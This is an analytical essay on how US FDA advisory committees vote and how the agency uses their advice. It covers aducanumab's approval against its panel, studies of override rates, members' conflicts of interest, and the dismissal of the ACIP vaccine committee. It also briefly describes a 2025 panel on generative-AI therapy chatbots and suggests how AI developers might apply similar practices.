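Some questions combine several judgements. "Do the benefits outweigh the risks?" requires estimates of both and a view of how to weigh them against each other. In 2007 the FDA also asked about the risk separately, so it learned that most members thought the drug dangerous to the heart and still wanted it available. On its own, the 22 to 1 vote to keep the drug available would have suggested that the panel thought it was safe. The 2010 ballot on what to do about the drug combined even more judgements. Abraham Thomas pointed out that doctors had other drugs to prescribe, while Arthur Moss refused to vote for withdrawal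 and wanted to use his vote to tell the FDA that it should have required a proper trial years earlier.

Members may also read a legal standard differently, or apply one that conflicts with their own opinion. In April 2016 an FDA panel considered eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal disease that mostly affects boys. The company's main study had only 12 patients. The panel voted 7 to 3 against full approval, with three abstentions, and 7 to 6 against accelerated approval (Brennan 2016, *FDA Panel Votes Against Approval for Sarepta DMD Drug*). In the vote on accelerated approval, members had to decide whether the company had provided "substantial evidence from adequate and well-controlled studies" of an effect on a muscle protein, according to Xconomy's *Near-Term FDA Nod Unlikely For Duchenne Drug After Negative Vote*.

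Bruce Ovbiagele, a neurologist on the panel, voted against approval. "The drug definitely works, but the question was framed differently," he said, as quoted in Medical Xpress' *FDA panel votes against approval of eteplirsen for DMD* (2016). Anyone who saw only the count would assume that he doubted the drug. The FDA needed two answers from him, one about the drug and one about the legal standard for approval. The ballot recorded only the second, which lawyers would defend because the FDA has to apply that standard whatever its advisers believe. FDA officials also disagreed about the standard. An internal FDA document traced their dispute to whether the protein findings were "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", and the agency approved the drug that September.

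### The FDA's advice on writing questions

In its 2008 guidance on voting, the FDA recommends questions with few qualifiers, no leading language and no double or triple negatives. Members should see the questions in their briefing materials where possible. Before members vote on a question, the chair or an official should invite questions about its meaning, and the chair can hold a second vote on a reworded version.

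This would catch a confusing sentence, but the rosiglitazone options were not confusing. The FDA's recommendations do not cover how many answers to offer, which side should carry the burden of proof, or how to add up votes spread over several options. For the last of these, an agency could announce before the meeting how it will interpret the count. It could also ask members to rank the options, so that it would not have to assume their second choices. Both steps are easy to do and make it harder for anyone to pick a favourable total afterwards.

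Clear wording also cannot help members who don't know what the agency can do. DiAngelo (2024), in *What we heard at FDA's listening session on Advisory Committee processes*, describes a device panel that argued at length for judging cancer screening tests by whether they reduced deaths. The FDA's head of diagnostics had to explain that the law did not allow the agency to use that measure for this type of application. The panel may well have been right about the science, but the agency could not act on its advice.

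### Whether panels should vote at all

As FDA commissioner, Robert Califf wanted more meetings and fewer votes. In 2023 he argued against "gladiator votes", which made it look as though outside experts decided whether a drug reached the market. The officials who do decide lack knowledge of the field, and they learn it from members' reasons. The cases above give this argument some force. Ovbiagele's explanation was far more informative than Ovbiagele's vote, and everyone could quote the rosiglitazone count, but it didn't settle what the panel wanted.

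Other FDA officials disagreed. *FDA officials argue for retaining advisory committee votes* (Eglovitch, 2024) reports that Peter Stein, who ran the Office of New Drugs, valued votes because members then have to explain why they said yes or no. Richard Pazdur, the head of the cancer centre, added that companies "hear what they want to hear" in meetings, and that a vote gives clarity. Steinbrook (2024), of the advocacy group Public Citizen, argued in *Optimizing the Food and Drug Administration's Use of and Processes for Advisory Committees* that without a vote, the agency or the company can more easily spin the discussion and disregard the advice. He also argued that a vote makes the agency more likely to explain publicly why it went against the panel.

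A meeting in April 2023 supports the case for voting. The FDA wanted to know whether the panel thought a proposed design for a long-term trial of opioid painkillers was good enough, but it asked for a discussion rather than a vote. According to Pink Sheet's *No Vote, No Mandate?*, the responsible FDA director, Rigoberto Roca, realised during the meeting that he needed each member's answer and asked for it. Staff advised the chair that he could not ask each member in turn on a "discussion" question. Nearly everyone answered anyway, but so tentatively that the FDA would struggle to defend the lukewarm endorsement to critics in Congress.

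A survey of 400 current and former panel members found 95% in favour of keeping votes, although PharmaVoice notes that the consultancy behind it has clients who appear before the panels. Califf mainly objects to treating the count as the advice, which an agency can avoid without abolishing the count. GlaxoSmithKline presented the rosiglitazone vote favourably, but its statement had to include the 12 members who wanted the drug withdrawn. A company summarising a discussion would not have been under the same pressure to mention them. When the decision-maker faces a definite choice, a vote with published reasons therefore seems better than either alone.

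The FDA has since moved towards having fewer panels. In September 2025 its drug chief, George Tidmarsh, said the agency "would like to get away" from panels that vote on individual drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reported that the agency held fewer meetings that year and went against votes more often. RAPS reported critics' argument that the commissioner, Marty Makary, justified removing warnings from hormone therapies by citing a specially chosen "expert panel" that had not been answering any question from the agency. Tidmarsh and Makary have since left their posts.

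### An AI panel that did not vote

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met on 6 November 2025 to discuss medical devices that use generative AI to treat mental illness. The FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices by then, but none of this kind. It asked the committee to consider a hypothetical therapy chatbot built on a large language model, which a doctor prescribes to an adult with major depression who has refused ordinary therapy. Members were to discuss its probable benefits and risks, possible safeguards, the evidence the FDA should require before and after release, and the label. They then considered three broader versions: one sold without a prescription to people with a diagnosis, one that diagnosed and treated depression by itself, and one that did the same for several conditions. Finally, the FDA asked what would change if the users were children or adolescents.

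The official records contain no vote. This was not unusual, since no company had applied for approval and the FDA typically does not hold votes on matters such as trial design. But the records show little about how much members disagreed. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) mostly reports what "the Committee agreed" or "discussed", and in one place what "several members" agreed. It does not give the number of members who held each view.

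The signed minutes, the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), differ considerably from the 24-hour summary. According to the 24-hour summary, the committee was "more comfortable" with treating mild symptoms and saw potential benefits in AI diagnosis that needed better understanding. According to the minutes, it considered all three bolder versions significantly riskier than the prescription device and thought current AI could not reliably perform the tasks that diagnosis requires. The minutes also record "strong discomfort" with any non-prescription or autonomous use by young people, which the 24-hour summary leaves out. A company and its opponents could therefore each quote an FDA document to support their position.

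The minutes of the open discussion record individual objections, but the committee's answers omit most of them. Tom Maddox argued that reminding users they are talking to a machine would not stop them from trusting it too much, and that regulators might have to limit what such systems may do. The committee recommended telling users that they are talking to an AI, but its answers do not mention Maddox's doubt. Another participant, Dr Clarkson, asked whether developers, clinicians or patients would be responsible when a device caused harm. The FDA had not asked the committee that question, and the answers do not address it.

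The broad agreement in these records is a little surprising, because the three psychiatrists in the experiment by Jafari and colleagues disagreed widely about what makes a good reply to a suicidal person. The committee may have been united, or its members may have agreed only on points that are easy to accept, such as that trials should be rigorous and that safeguards matter. The FDA could have found out by asking each member, after the discussion, which of the four versions they would be willing to see tested in patients, what result would change their mind, and whether they had enough expertise to judge.

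## Aducanumab: a regulator approves against its panel's advice

In November 2020 an FDA panel voted almost unanimously that the evidence for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, was not good enough. The agency approved the drug seven months later. It agreed with the panel about the trials but based the approval on a legal ground that it had never put to the panel.

Aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, is an antibody that patients receive by monthly infusion. It binds to amyloid beta, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and is meant to clear those plaques. Biogen ran two large trials of similar design, Study 301 with 1,647 participants and Study 302 with 1,638. In March 2019 it stopped both because a planned analysis of their pooled data suggested they would fail.

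With further data, the two trials' results then differed. In Study 302, patients on the high dose declined about 22% less than those on placebo, according to the review *FDA-Approved Passive Immunization Treatments Against Aβ in Alzheimer's Disease*. High-dose patients in Study 301 did slightly worse than those on placebo (*Is Aducanumab for LMICs?*). Biogen based its application on Study 302, with support from Study 103, an early trial with 197 participants.

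### The panel's four votes

The committee met online on 6 November 2020. The FDA's *Draft Questions* (2020) called for four votes, each with the options "yes", "no" or "uncertain". *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab* (Oakes, 2020) reported the results.

| Question, in shortened form | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Study 302, viewed without regard for Study 301, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
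| Does Study 103 provide supportive evidence that it works? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug acts on the underlying disease process? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| In light of all the studies, is it reasonable to treat Study 302 as the primary evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

Several members objected to the questions as well as the evidence. Michael Gold, the panel's non-voting industry representative, had "real serious issues" with separating two trials of identical design. The FDA and Biogen had issued a joint briefing document, and some members found it hard to tell which views were the agency's. The FDA's statistician, Tristan Massie, saw no compelling evidence that the drug slowed the disease and wanted another study, but the agency did not give him a separate presentation. Scott Emerson, a biostatistician on the panel, called the case the members heard "terrifically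 one-sided".

### The FDA's reasons

On 7 June 2021 the FDA gave aducanumab accelerated approval. This route lets the agency approve a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as a brain scan that stands in for a benefit patients would notice. The law requires only that the effect be "reasonably likely" to predict that benefit. The company must then run another trial to test whether the drug provides the benefit.

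Three senior officials explained the agency's reasoning in *Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer Disease* (Dunn, Stein and Cavazzoni, 2021). They accepted the panel's view that the trials could not convincingly show a clinical benefit on their own, but they thought the trials strongly suggested one. In Study 302, patients on the high dose did better on the main measure, a rating of memory, thinking and daily life, and on three other scales that overlap only modestly with it. The small early trial also suggested a benefit. Even in the failed trial, patients with more exposure to the drug tended to do better, according to the agency's modelling.

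The argument for the surrogate was that aducanumab clearly reduced plaque in every trial that measured it. The other antibodies against amyloid that had failed had removed little or no plaque, while newer ones that removed more had shown signs of benefit. Peter Stein told reporters that the FDA had found a strong relationship between plaque reduction and clinical benefit across seven drugs (Medical Xpress, 2021).

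The officials also considered the harm they could do by wrongly approving the drug or wrongly rejecting it. Brain scans showed swelling or small bleeds in 41% of patients on the drug and 10% of those on placebo, but about three-quarters of these cases caused no symptoms and serious ones were rare. Patients who had to wait for another trial would lose memory and abilities that no later treatment could restore. Many patients and families had told the agency that they would accept some uncertainty for earlier access.

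This is a serious argument, and its last part concerns how much risk is acceptable, which was for the agency to decide. The argument about plaque is weaker. Aducanumab also reduced plaque in Study 301, but patients in that trial did not benefit. The FDA's explanations, such as differences in how fast patients' disease progressed, came from analyses that researchers ran after seeing the results. The comparison across seven drugs included aducanumab itself. Michael Carome of Public Citizen told Medical Xpress that the approval would raise false hope, might bankrupt Medicare and would hold back the development of other treatments.

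The FDA never asked the panel whether reducing plaque was likely to help patients. Cavazzoni acknowledged in *FDA's Decision to Approve New Treatment for Alzheimer's Disease* that the panel had not discussed accelerated approval. The third vote came closest to addressing whether reducing plaque would help, and six of the eleven members voted "uncertain". But that question also covered the protein tau and signs of nerve damage, so a member could have been sure about plaque and still voted "uncertain".

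Whether the FDA overrode its panel therefore depends on how one reads the panel's advice. The agency accepted the panel's answer to the fourth question, that Study 302 could not serve as the main proof, but it still approved a drug that ten of the eleven members thought unproven.

### Resignations, inquiries and the end of the drug

Three committee members resigned in protest. Janet Woodcock, by then the FDA's acting commissioner, asked for an independent investigation of contacts between Biogen and agency officials. In December 2021 the European and Japanese regulators declined to approve the drug, as *Conventional Versus New Treatment* notes.

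Congressional staff ran their own 18-month inquiry, which ended with the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees' *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022). They called the approval process "rife with irregularities" and described an "atypical collaboration" between the FDA and the company, Fortune (2022) reported. They counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in 12 months, according to *Congressional Report Exposes Flaws in Alzheimer's Drug Approval, Demands Reform*. They also found that the FDA had insisted for months that it would consider only traditional approval, as Healthcare Packaging noted. If so, the agency may not have been planning accelerated approval when it wrote the panel's questions.

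Frequent contact with a company does not prove that officials misjudged the evidence. According to Good Morning America, the FDA told ABC News that it had based the decision on its scientific evaluation of the data. The agency also said it had begun making changes in line with the committees' recommendations.

After the approval, Biogen first priced aducanumab at $56,000 a year. Insurers, including Medicare, refused to cover it, and the company's chief executive resigned, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Federal investigation blames FDA, Biogen for Aduhelm scandal*. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would give up the drug and end the confirmatory trial. The FDA had justified the approval partly by promising that this trial would settle the remaining doubt. Because it never did, nobody found out whether the panel or the agency was right about the drug's effect on patients.

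### How often the FDA goes against its panels

The FDA's approval of aducanumab against its panel's advice was unusual. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang et al., 2019) examined 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015 and found that the agency's decision differed from the panel's recommendation 22% of the time. The agency was less likely to disagree when the panel was more united, so approving a drug after a vote with ten against and none in favour was rarer still.

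The FDA was stricter than its panel in three-quarters of those disagreements. Fierce Biotech's *FDA goes against AdComm votes 22% of the time, study finds* reports 62 stricter decisions and 21 more lenient ones. Almost half of the stricter decisions came in 2008 and 2009, and less than a tenth in the last two years of the study.

A later study, *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023), seems to contradict this. It covered drug committees from 2010 to 2021 and found that the FDA's actions matched 262 of 298 votes (88%). On first approvals, the agency approved 142 of the 147 drugs that panels had supported (97%) but turned down only 40 of the 60 they had opposed (67%). By this count, when the FDA disagreed with its panels, it was usually more lenient. Aaron Kesselheim, a co-author of the study, had sat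 on the aducanumab committee.

The two studies conflict mainly because they stopped counting at different times. Zhang and colleagues followed each product for one year after the vote. Daval and colleagues counted one year after the vote and again in November 2022, and their results for first approvals reversed between the two counts.

| When counted | Approved after a vote in favour | Not approved after a vote against | FDA stricter than panel | FDA more lenient than panel |
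|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year after the vote | 127 of 149 (85%) | 58 of 66 (88%) | 22 | 8 |
| November 2022 | 142 of 147 (97%) | 40 of 60 (67%) | 5 | 20 |

The later count leaves out eight votes that a second vote on the same drug replaced. After one year, the FDA had been stricter than its panels in 22 of 30 disagreements (73%), very close to the share that Zhang and colleagues found. The agency later approved more of the drugs, which turned disagreements into agreements where panels had supported the drug and agreements into disagreements where they had opposed it.

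Many of the late approvals were probably not real overrides. When the FDA approved a drug after a vote against it, the median delay was 700 days, which is long enough for a company to produce new evidence. One panel advised waiting for trial results before extending the cancer drug pembrolizumab to a type of breast cancer. The FDA waited for the results and then approved the new use. Daval and colleagues discuss this case among the disagreements, although the agency had followed its panel's advice. Panels also advised waiting for trial results on two other cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, but the FDA approved both before the results arrived.

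The eight approvals within a year are therefore a better measure of how often the FDA approves a drug that its panel has just opposed, which is about 12% of the time. Aducanumab belongs in this group because the FDA approved it seven months after its panel's vote.

Genevieve Kanter, a health policy researcher at the University of Southern California, took the later figures as a sign that the FDA was looking for reasons to approve drugs. *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations, study says* (Craven, 2023) reports her suggestion that the agency was really asking panels, "What is preventing this drug from being approved right now?" If so, the FDA would treat a vote against a drug as a list of problems to solve. This interpretation fits the six drugs that panels first opposed and then supported at a second meeting, all of which the FDA approved. However, the one-year figures do not show the same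 tendency, since the agency followed favourable and unfavourable votes almost equally often.

### Why agreement does not prove influence

An agency could agree with its panels 88% of the time without their advice ever changing its decision, just as two doctors who look at the same X-ray will usually agree even if neither hears the other's opinion.

In the one-year figures, panels supported 69% of the drugs and the FDA approved 63%. If the votes and decisions had been unrelated, they would still have matched about 55% of the time by chance. They actually matched 86% of the time. Panels could have raised the rate by influencing the FDA, but it could also have been higher because both relied on the same evidence. Daval and colleagues list three explanations: panels often convince the FDA, panels predict what it was already going to do, or the FDA arranges the meeting to favour the answer it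 wants.

The agency has several ways to do the last of these. It chooses which products go to a panel, writes the questions, briefs the members and brings in temporary ones. These methods do not always work. The FDA's questions and presentations on aducanumab leaned towards the drug, but the panel voted against it.

An agency can avoid an unwelcome vote more reliably by not asking its panel to vote. In 2021 the FDA's vaccine committee declined to endorse a third dose of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine for the general population. A few months later the agency authorised that dose without consulting the committee again. Overrides like this are easy to miss in a study that compares votes with decisions, because the committee didn't vote before the second decision.

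Cases where a panel disagrees with the agency's staff are more informative. In July 2026 a panel considered a melanoma treatment from the company Replimune, which the FDA had already rejected twice. Agency scientists argued that the company had not clearly shown that the treatment worked. *Replimune melanoma drug wins support of FDA panel* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the panel voted 10 to 3 that the results were meaningful. If an agency changes course after such a vote, the panel probably influenced it, but if it changes course only when its own staff agree with the panel, the panel may be adding little.

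But a panel that contradicts the staff can be wrong. In the same month, another committee rejected the staff's advice and recommended letting specialist pharmacies dispense two peptides, which people inject in the hope of better energy or sleep (Semuels, *An FDA Committee Just Voted in Favor of Peptides*, 2026). *Peptides, RP1 advisory committees will test FDA's credibility* (BioCentury, 2026) had reported before the meeting that seven of the members had ties to peptide businesses.

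To find out whether its panels affect its decisions, an agency could write down a provisional decision, with reasons, before each meeting and compare it with the final one. AI companies and regulators could do the same with almost no extra work. They would have to keep the provisional decision from the panel until after the vote, so that members did not simply follow it.

### The decline in FDA panels

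The FDA's high rate of agreement with its panels also applies to a shrinking share of its decisions. Panels had reviewed more than half of the new drugs it approved in 2010, but only 6% of those it approved in 2021. The number of drug committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. Daval and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including the cost of preparing for meetings, the pandemic and greater reliance on internal reviews.

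Although the FDA held fewer panel meetings, its rate of disagreement with panels stayed roughly constant from 2010 to 2021. If the agency were saving panels for the hardest cases, we would expect that rate to have risen. According to Craven (2022), in *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased*, the agency gave only broad reasons for not consulting a panel. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a drug had skipped the panel because the case was easy or because the vote might have been awkward.

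The FDA nearly stopped convening advisory panels in 2025. In April, the health department dismissed most of the staff who organised the meetings, according to STAT's *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*. Vinay Prasad, then the FDA's head of biologics, cancelled a planned meeting on Capricor's treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and the agency rejected the treatment in July. No panel met on a drug application for the next nine months.

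BioSpace reported that the FDA went against three of that year's seven panel votes, compared with 16% of votes from 2020 to 2024. It approved two drugs that panels had opposed and rejected one that a panel had supported. Seven votes are too few to establish a change of policy, because even if the true rate had stayed at 16%, three or more disagreements would have happened about 9% of the time.

The agency began publishing its rejection letters promptly, but Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, told KFF Health News that the letters were not equivalent to panel meetings. Outsiders can comment at a panel meeting before the agency decides, whereas a letter explains a decision it has already made.

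Meetings on drug applications resumed on 30 April 2026, with two AstraZeneca cancer drugs, according to BioSpace's *FDA's end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'*. Prasad and Commissioner Makary both left the agency that spring. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, wanted more panels and used them to revisit some of the FDA's decisions under Makary, including those on the Replimune and Capricor treatments, which went before a committee in July. The committee had only four standing members, and the FDA did not have to name the full line-up until two days before each meeting, BioSpace reported.

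The panel voted 9 to 3 against Capricor's treatment (Al-Faruque, 2026, *This Week at FDA*), and in November the FDA rejected it again. The agency can evidently explain a contested decision in public when it wants to, since this time it published an unusual statement of its reasons, including violations of the study's blinding rules and changes to the statistical plan after the fact (Wu, 2026, *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*).

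In under two years, the FDA almost abandoned its panels and then brought them back, mostly because its leadership changed. It is unclear whether the revival will last. The White House withdrew its nominee for commissioner in November (Gardner, 2026, *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton*).

### What an override should require

US law limits the FDA's discretion only slightly. Craven (2026) noted in *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements* that the agency must hold drug panels "regularly and at appropriate intervals". Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the responsible official also has 90 days after a panel's recommendation to tell the affected parties the agency's decision, or why it has not yet made one, and the agency must document its rationale. If it approves a wholly new drug without consulting a panel, it must summarise its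 reasons in the approval letter. The act does not require the agency to answer the panel's objections one by one or to publish that answer. It also does not cover companies that overrule their own advisers, as the Taser maker Axon did in 2022.

The FDA rarely explains why it disagreed with a panel, but it did for aducanumab. According to Alzforum, Billy Dunn, the head of the agency's neuroscience office, wrote to the committee to explain the decision. The agency's published review also included a "response and rebuttal" section on the panel's concerns. An earlier study by Daval and colleagues, which Craven summarised in 2022, recommends that section as a model.

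A decision-maker who overrides a panel should at least give written reasons. Writing them takes little effort, and a decision-maker who cannot give any probably should not override the panel. Written reasons are most useful when they identify what the disagreement is about. In the aducanumab case, the FDA shared the panel's view of the trials, relied on a claim about plaque that the panel had not assessed, and accepted more uncertainty because the disease does irreversible harm. Readers could not have learned this from a statement that the agency had "considered the panel's advice".

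Three panel members resigned even though the FDA explained its decision more fully than usual. The FDA had not asked the panel whether less plaque was reasonably likely to mean slower decline, which was the ground on which it approved the drug, although it had seven months in which to hold another online meeting. A decision-maker should therefore consult its panel again when it intends to rely on an argument or evidence that members have not seen. A second consultation would be pointless if the decision-maker only weighed the same evidence differently, and requiring one for every override would give the panel an unintended power to delay. For an AI model that will be out of date in months, the second consultation might have to be a written ballot that takes a few days.

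A time limit suits overrides that depend on evidence still to come. The FDA required a confirmatory trial of aducanumab and could have begun proceedings to withdraw the drug if the trial had failed, but the drug stayed on sale by default until the results arrived. If the approval had expired on a fixed date unless Biogen delivered the results, Biogen would have borne the consequences of delay, though patients could also have lost a useful drug because a trial had recruited slowly.

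The same arrangement would work for an AI model that runs only on the developer's servers, because the developer can switch it off. Once the developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall the copies, so a decision-maker who wants to release weights against a panel's advice should get the missing evidence first.

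## Conflicts of interest and the choice of members on US drug and vaccine committees

An official who expects unwelcome advice from a panel can replace its members instead of overriding its vote, and can cite conflicts of interest as the reason. A conflict of interest is a financial or other tie that could bias a member's judgement, or reasonably appear to. Most panels exclude some experts on those grounds. In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., cited such conflicts when he dismissed every member of the country's main vaccine committee.

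### Disclosure, recusal and waivers

US law generally bars committee members from meetings that could affect their own finances or those of a spouse or child. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), an audit by the investigative arm of Congress, explains how the FDA applies this rule. Before a meeting, members list their relevant investments, jobs, consulting work and grants on a confidential form. They need to report speaking fees and expert-witness work only from the past 12 months. The agency relies on what members declare and does not check other sources.

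A member with a conflict of interest can stand aside (recusal), or the FDA can grant a waiver that lets the member take part. It may grant a waiver if the interest is too small to matter or if the need for the member's expertise outweighs the conflict. In January 2025, for example, a member who owned stock worth $25,000 to $50,000 in two competing companies received a waiver to help judge an injection for leg pain. The FDA must publish the size of the interest and its reasons for the waiver at least 15 days before the meeting. It can also authorise the participation of members who have no financial conflict but might appear partial, such as a close associate of someone with a stake in the outcome. It generally may not disclose those authorisations.

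Some fields have many more conflicts than others. Members of the FDA's cancer drug committee stood aside for 57 of 673 invitations between June 2018 and September 2024, and the agency granted 24 waivers. On its two opioid committees, members stood aside for 15 of 496 invitations up to May 2025, and the agency granted one waiver. Outsiders cannot check whether the FDA treats similar cases alike. The agency withdrew its guidance on how it judges financial conflicts in 2019 and had not replaced it by March 2026, although a 2012 act of Congress required new guidance.

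Strict conflict-of-interest rules can keep the best-informed people off a panel, because drug companies hire the people who know most about a disease. In a study for the FDA, Eastern Research Group found that standing members with more expertise were more likely to hold waivers, which let them serve despite a conflict. Citeline's *US FDA Advisory Committee Reboot (Part II)* asks whether the agency should exclude a doctor who helped run a drug's trial if she is one of the world's few experts on a rare disease. When an FDA committee considered whether the diabetes drug muraglitazar harmed the heart, no cardiologist took part, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict.

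Disclosure before a meeting also cannot reveal payments that members receive afterwards. According to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, 66 of 107 physicians who had advised the FDA on drug approvals later received payments from drug companies. A member could reasonably expect companies to remember the vote, though the later payments do not show that anyone voted in the hope of receiving one.

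### Whether members with ties vote differently

The clearest evidence of bias concerns members whose only ties are to the company seeking approval, known as the sponsor. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members of drug committees from 1997 to 2011. Members with sponsor-only ties had odds of voting in the sponsor's favour 1.49 times those of members without ties. If members without ties supported sponsors 60% of the time, those with sponsor-only ties would do so about 69% of the time. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors showed no clear difference from members without ties (an odds ratio of 1.16, well within chance).

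Members who sat on advisory boards only for the sponsor had odds almost five times as high, so in the same example they would support the drug about 88% of the time. This figure is probably too high, since Pham-Kanter tested several kinds of tie and the largest of several estimates tends to be an overestimate. But the direction is plausible. An adviser to one company has a continuing relationship with it and may have helped plan the drug's development, whereas someone who works for several companies depends less on any one of them.

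Joseph Golec and James Cooper found much less evidence that members with conflicts favor approval. Their first report, *FDA Advisory Committees* (Searle Civil Justice Institute, 2013), covered 5,719 votes on 416 drugs and other medicines from 1997 to 2012. Members with conflicts voted for approval 64.9% of the time and other members 62.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant once the analysis controlled for the type of member. Their later paper, *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (2019), found a weak positive relation between conflicts and approval votes under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. Under a broader definition, members with conflicts were significantly less likely to vote for approval.

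These results can be reconciled. In the 2013 data, 89% of conflicts involved a competitor and 24.5% involved the sponsor. These figures add up to more than 100%, so over half of the sponsor conflicts must have belonged to members who also had a competitor tie. Pham-Kanter found no clear bias in that group, so combining them with members who had ties only to the sponsor would hide most of the effect of sponsor-only ties. Golec and Cooper's estimate for sponsor ties was also positive, with an odds ratio of 1.23, but it was too imprecise to rule out either no effect or one as large as Pham-Kanter's.

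All the studies also cover only the members whom the FDA allowed to vote. If its staff exclude the people with the most serious ties, a weak effect among the rest may mean that the screening works, so it would not mean that the agency could safely stop screening.

Ties to industry also go together with expertise, which makes bias harder to detect. Suppose half of all drugs deserve approval. A member without ties votes for 80% of the good drugs and 30% of the bad ones, or 55% overall. A better-informed member, who consults for the industry, votes for 90% of the good drugs and 30% of the bad ones, or 60% overall. Comparing only their overall rates would make the consultant look biased, although the consultant makes fewer mistakes. A biased member would vote for more of the bad drugs as well as more of the good ones.

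Camara and Kyle, in *Experts and Financial Ties*, tried to separate members' skill from the bias associated with their industry ties, using a statistical model that estimates both. They used members' publications, degrees and research grants as evidence of expertise. Members with industry ties were more skilled and also more likely to vote for a drug. Removing the ties only slightly changed the estimated probability of a vote for approval. The result depends on the model, because nobody directly observes which drugs deserved approval.

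Golec and Cooper treated the FDA's final decisions as the right answers in their second report, also called *FDA Advisory Committees* (2015). They found that members with conflicts were about 40% less likely than others to disagree with a decision to approve. But the FDA decides after hearing the panel, so its decisions are not an independent check on the votes. Senior lawyers from Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline had also sat on the board of overseers of Golec and Cooper's institute.

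Financial conflicts of interest may be a bigger problem among the people who address a panel than among its members. A 2026 systematic review, *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, found mixed evidence on whether members' financial ties were linked to their votes. But members of the public who spoke at meetings had three to six times the odds of testifying in a product's favour if they had financial ties. The FDA encourages these speakers to disclose their ties but does not require it.

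### What removing members with conflicts would have changed

Removing members with conflicts would have changed very few recommendations. Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, studied votes at 76 FDA meetings from 2001 to 2004. Excluding everyone with a conflict would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8, but would not have reversed any result. In their first report, Golec and Cooper found that excluding members with conflicts would have changed only five recommendations, not all in the same direction. Excluding only members with ties to the sponsor would have changed none.

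The exception was the February 2005 meeting on Vioxx and two similar painkillers. Members who had received consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the votes of members who had conflicts, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. An average over many meetings can therefore be reassuring even though financial ties decide some of the closest and most important votes.

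These recounts assume that the remaining members would have voted the same way. They cannot show how colleagues with ties influenced the discussion, or who would have taken the empty seats. There is evidence on the second point from 2007, when Congress limited waivers for members with conflicts. Until then, 70% to 90% of the meetings in Golec and Cooper's data had included at least one voting member with a conflict. The share fell to 29% in 2008 and 3% in 2010. Cooper and Golec found that members' average expertise dropped sharply and that votes for approval became more common, the opposite of what the law's supporters had wanted.

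However, the FDA began introducing simultaneous voting that same year, and the 2007 law also required it to send more new drugs to committees or explain why it had not. Any of these changes could have affected approval votes. Congress lifted the limit on waivers in 2012.

### The dismissal of the vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive which vaccines. On 9 June 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 voting members. He wrote in the Wall Street Journal that the committee had been plagued by persistent conflicts of interest and had become little more than a rubber stamp.

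Declared conflicts were near their lowest level in decades. In JAMA that August, Genevieve Kanter, who had published the 2014 study as Pham-Kanter, and her colleagues reported that the share of ACIP members declaring a conflict had fallen from 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. The committee's rules barred members with a conflict from voting on the vaccine concerned.

Kennedy's case rested on past findings as well as current declarations. In 2000 a congressional investigation criticised the committee's handling of conflicts. In 2009 the health department's inspector general found that the CDC had failed to identify or resolve potential conflicts for 64% of the outside experts on its committees. Declarations also miss influences such as a shared professional outlook or the hope of future work. Kennedy argued that only replacing all 17 members could restore public confidence. His department added that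 the previous administration had appointed all of them, many in its last year, and that the new administration could not otherwise have appointed a majority until 2028.

Critics replied that the existing rules already allowed officials to exclude a member with a conflict, and that Kennedy had not shown that each of the 17 had one. Kennedy had said that 97% of members had conflicts, but the inspector general's 97% was the share of disclosure forms with at least one omission. That figure dated from 2007 and covered all of the CDC's committees.

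The critics have the better argument on conflicts. Poor disclosure is a reason to audit the forms, and a conflict is a reason to exclude the member who has it, but neither justifies dismissing members who have no conflict. The complaint about last-minute appointments is more serious, since an outgoing administration should not be able to control a panel for years. But that complaint concerns who should choose the members, and Kennedy could have made it without accusing the committee of corruption.

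Kennedy named eight replacements two days later, without the usual open call for nominations and months of vetting. One withdrew during the review of members' finances, so seven attended the first meeting. Reuters reported that two of the new members had been paid expert witnesses in lawsuits against the vaccine maker Merck. Like consulting for Merck, such work is a financial tie, but it would bias a member against the company. Kennedy added five more members in September.

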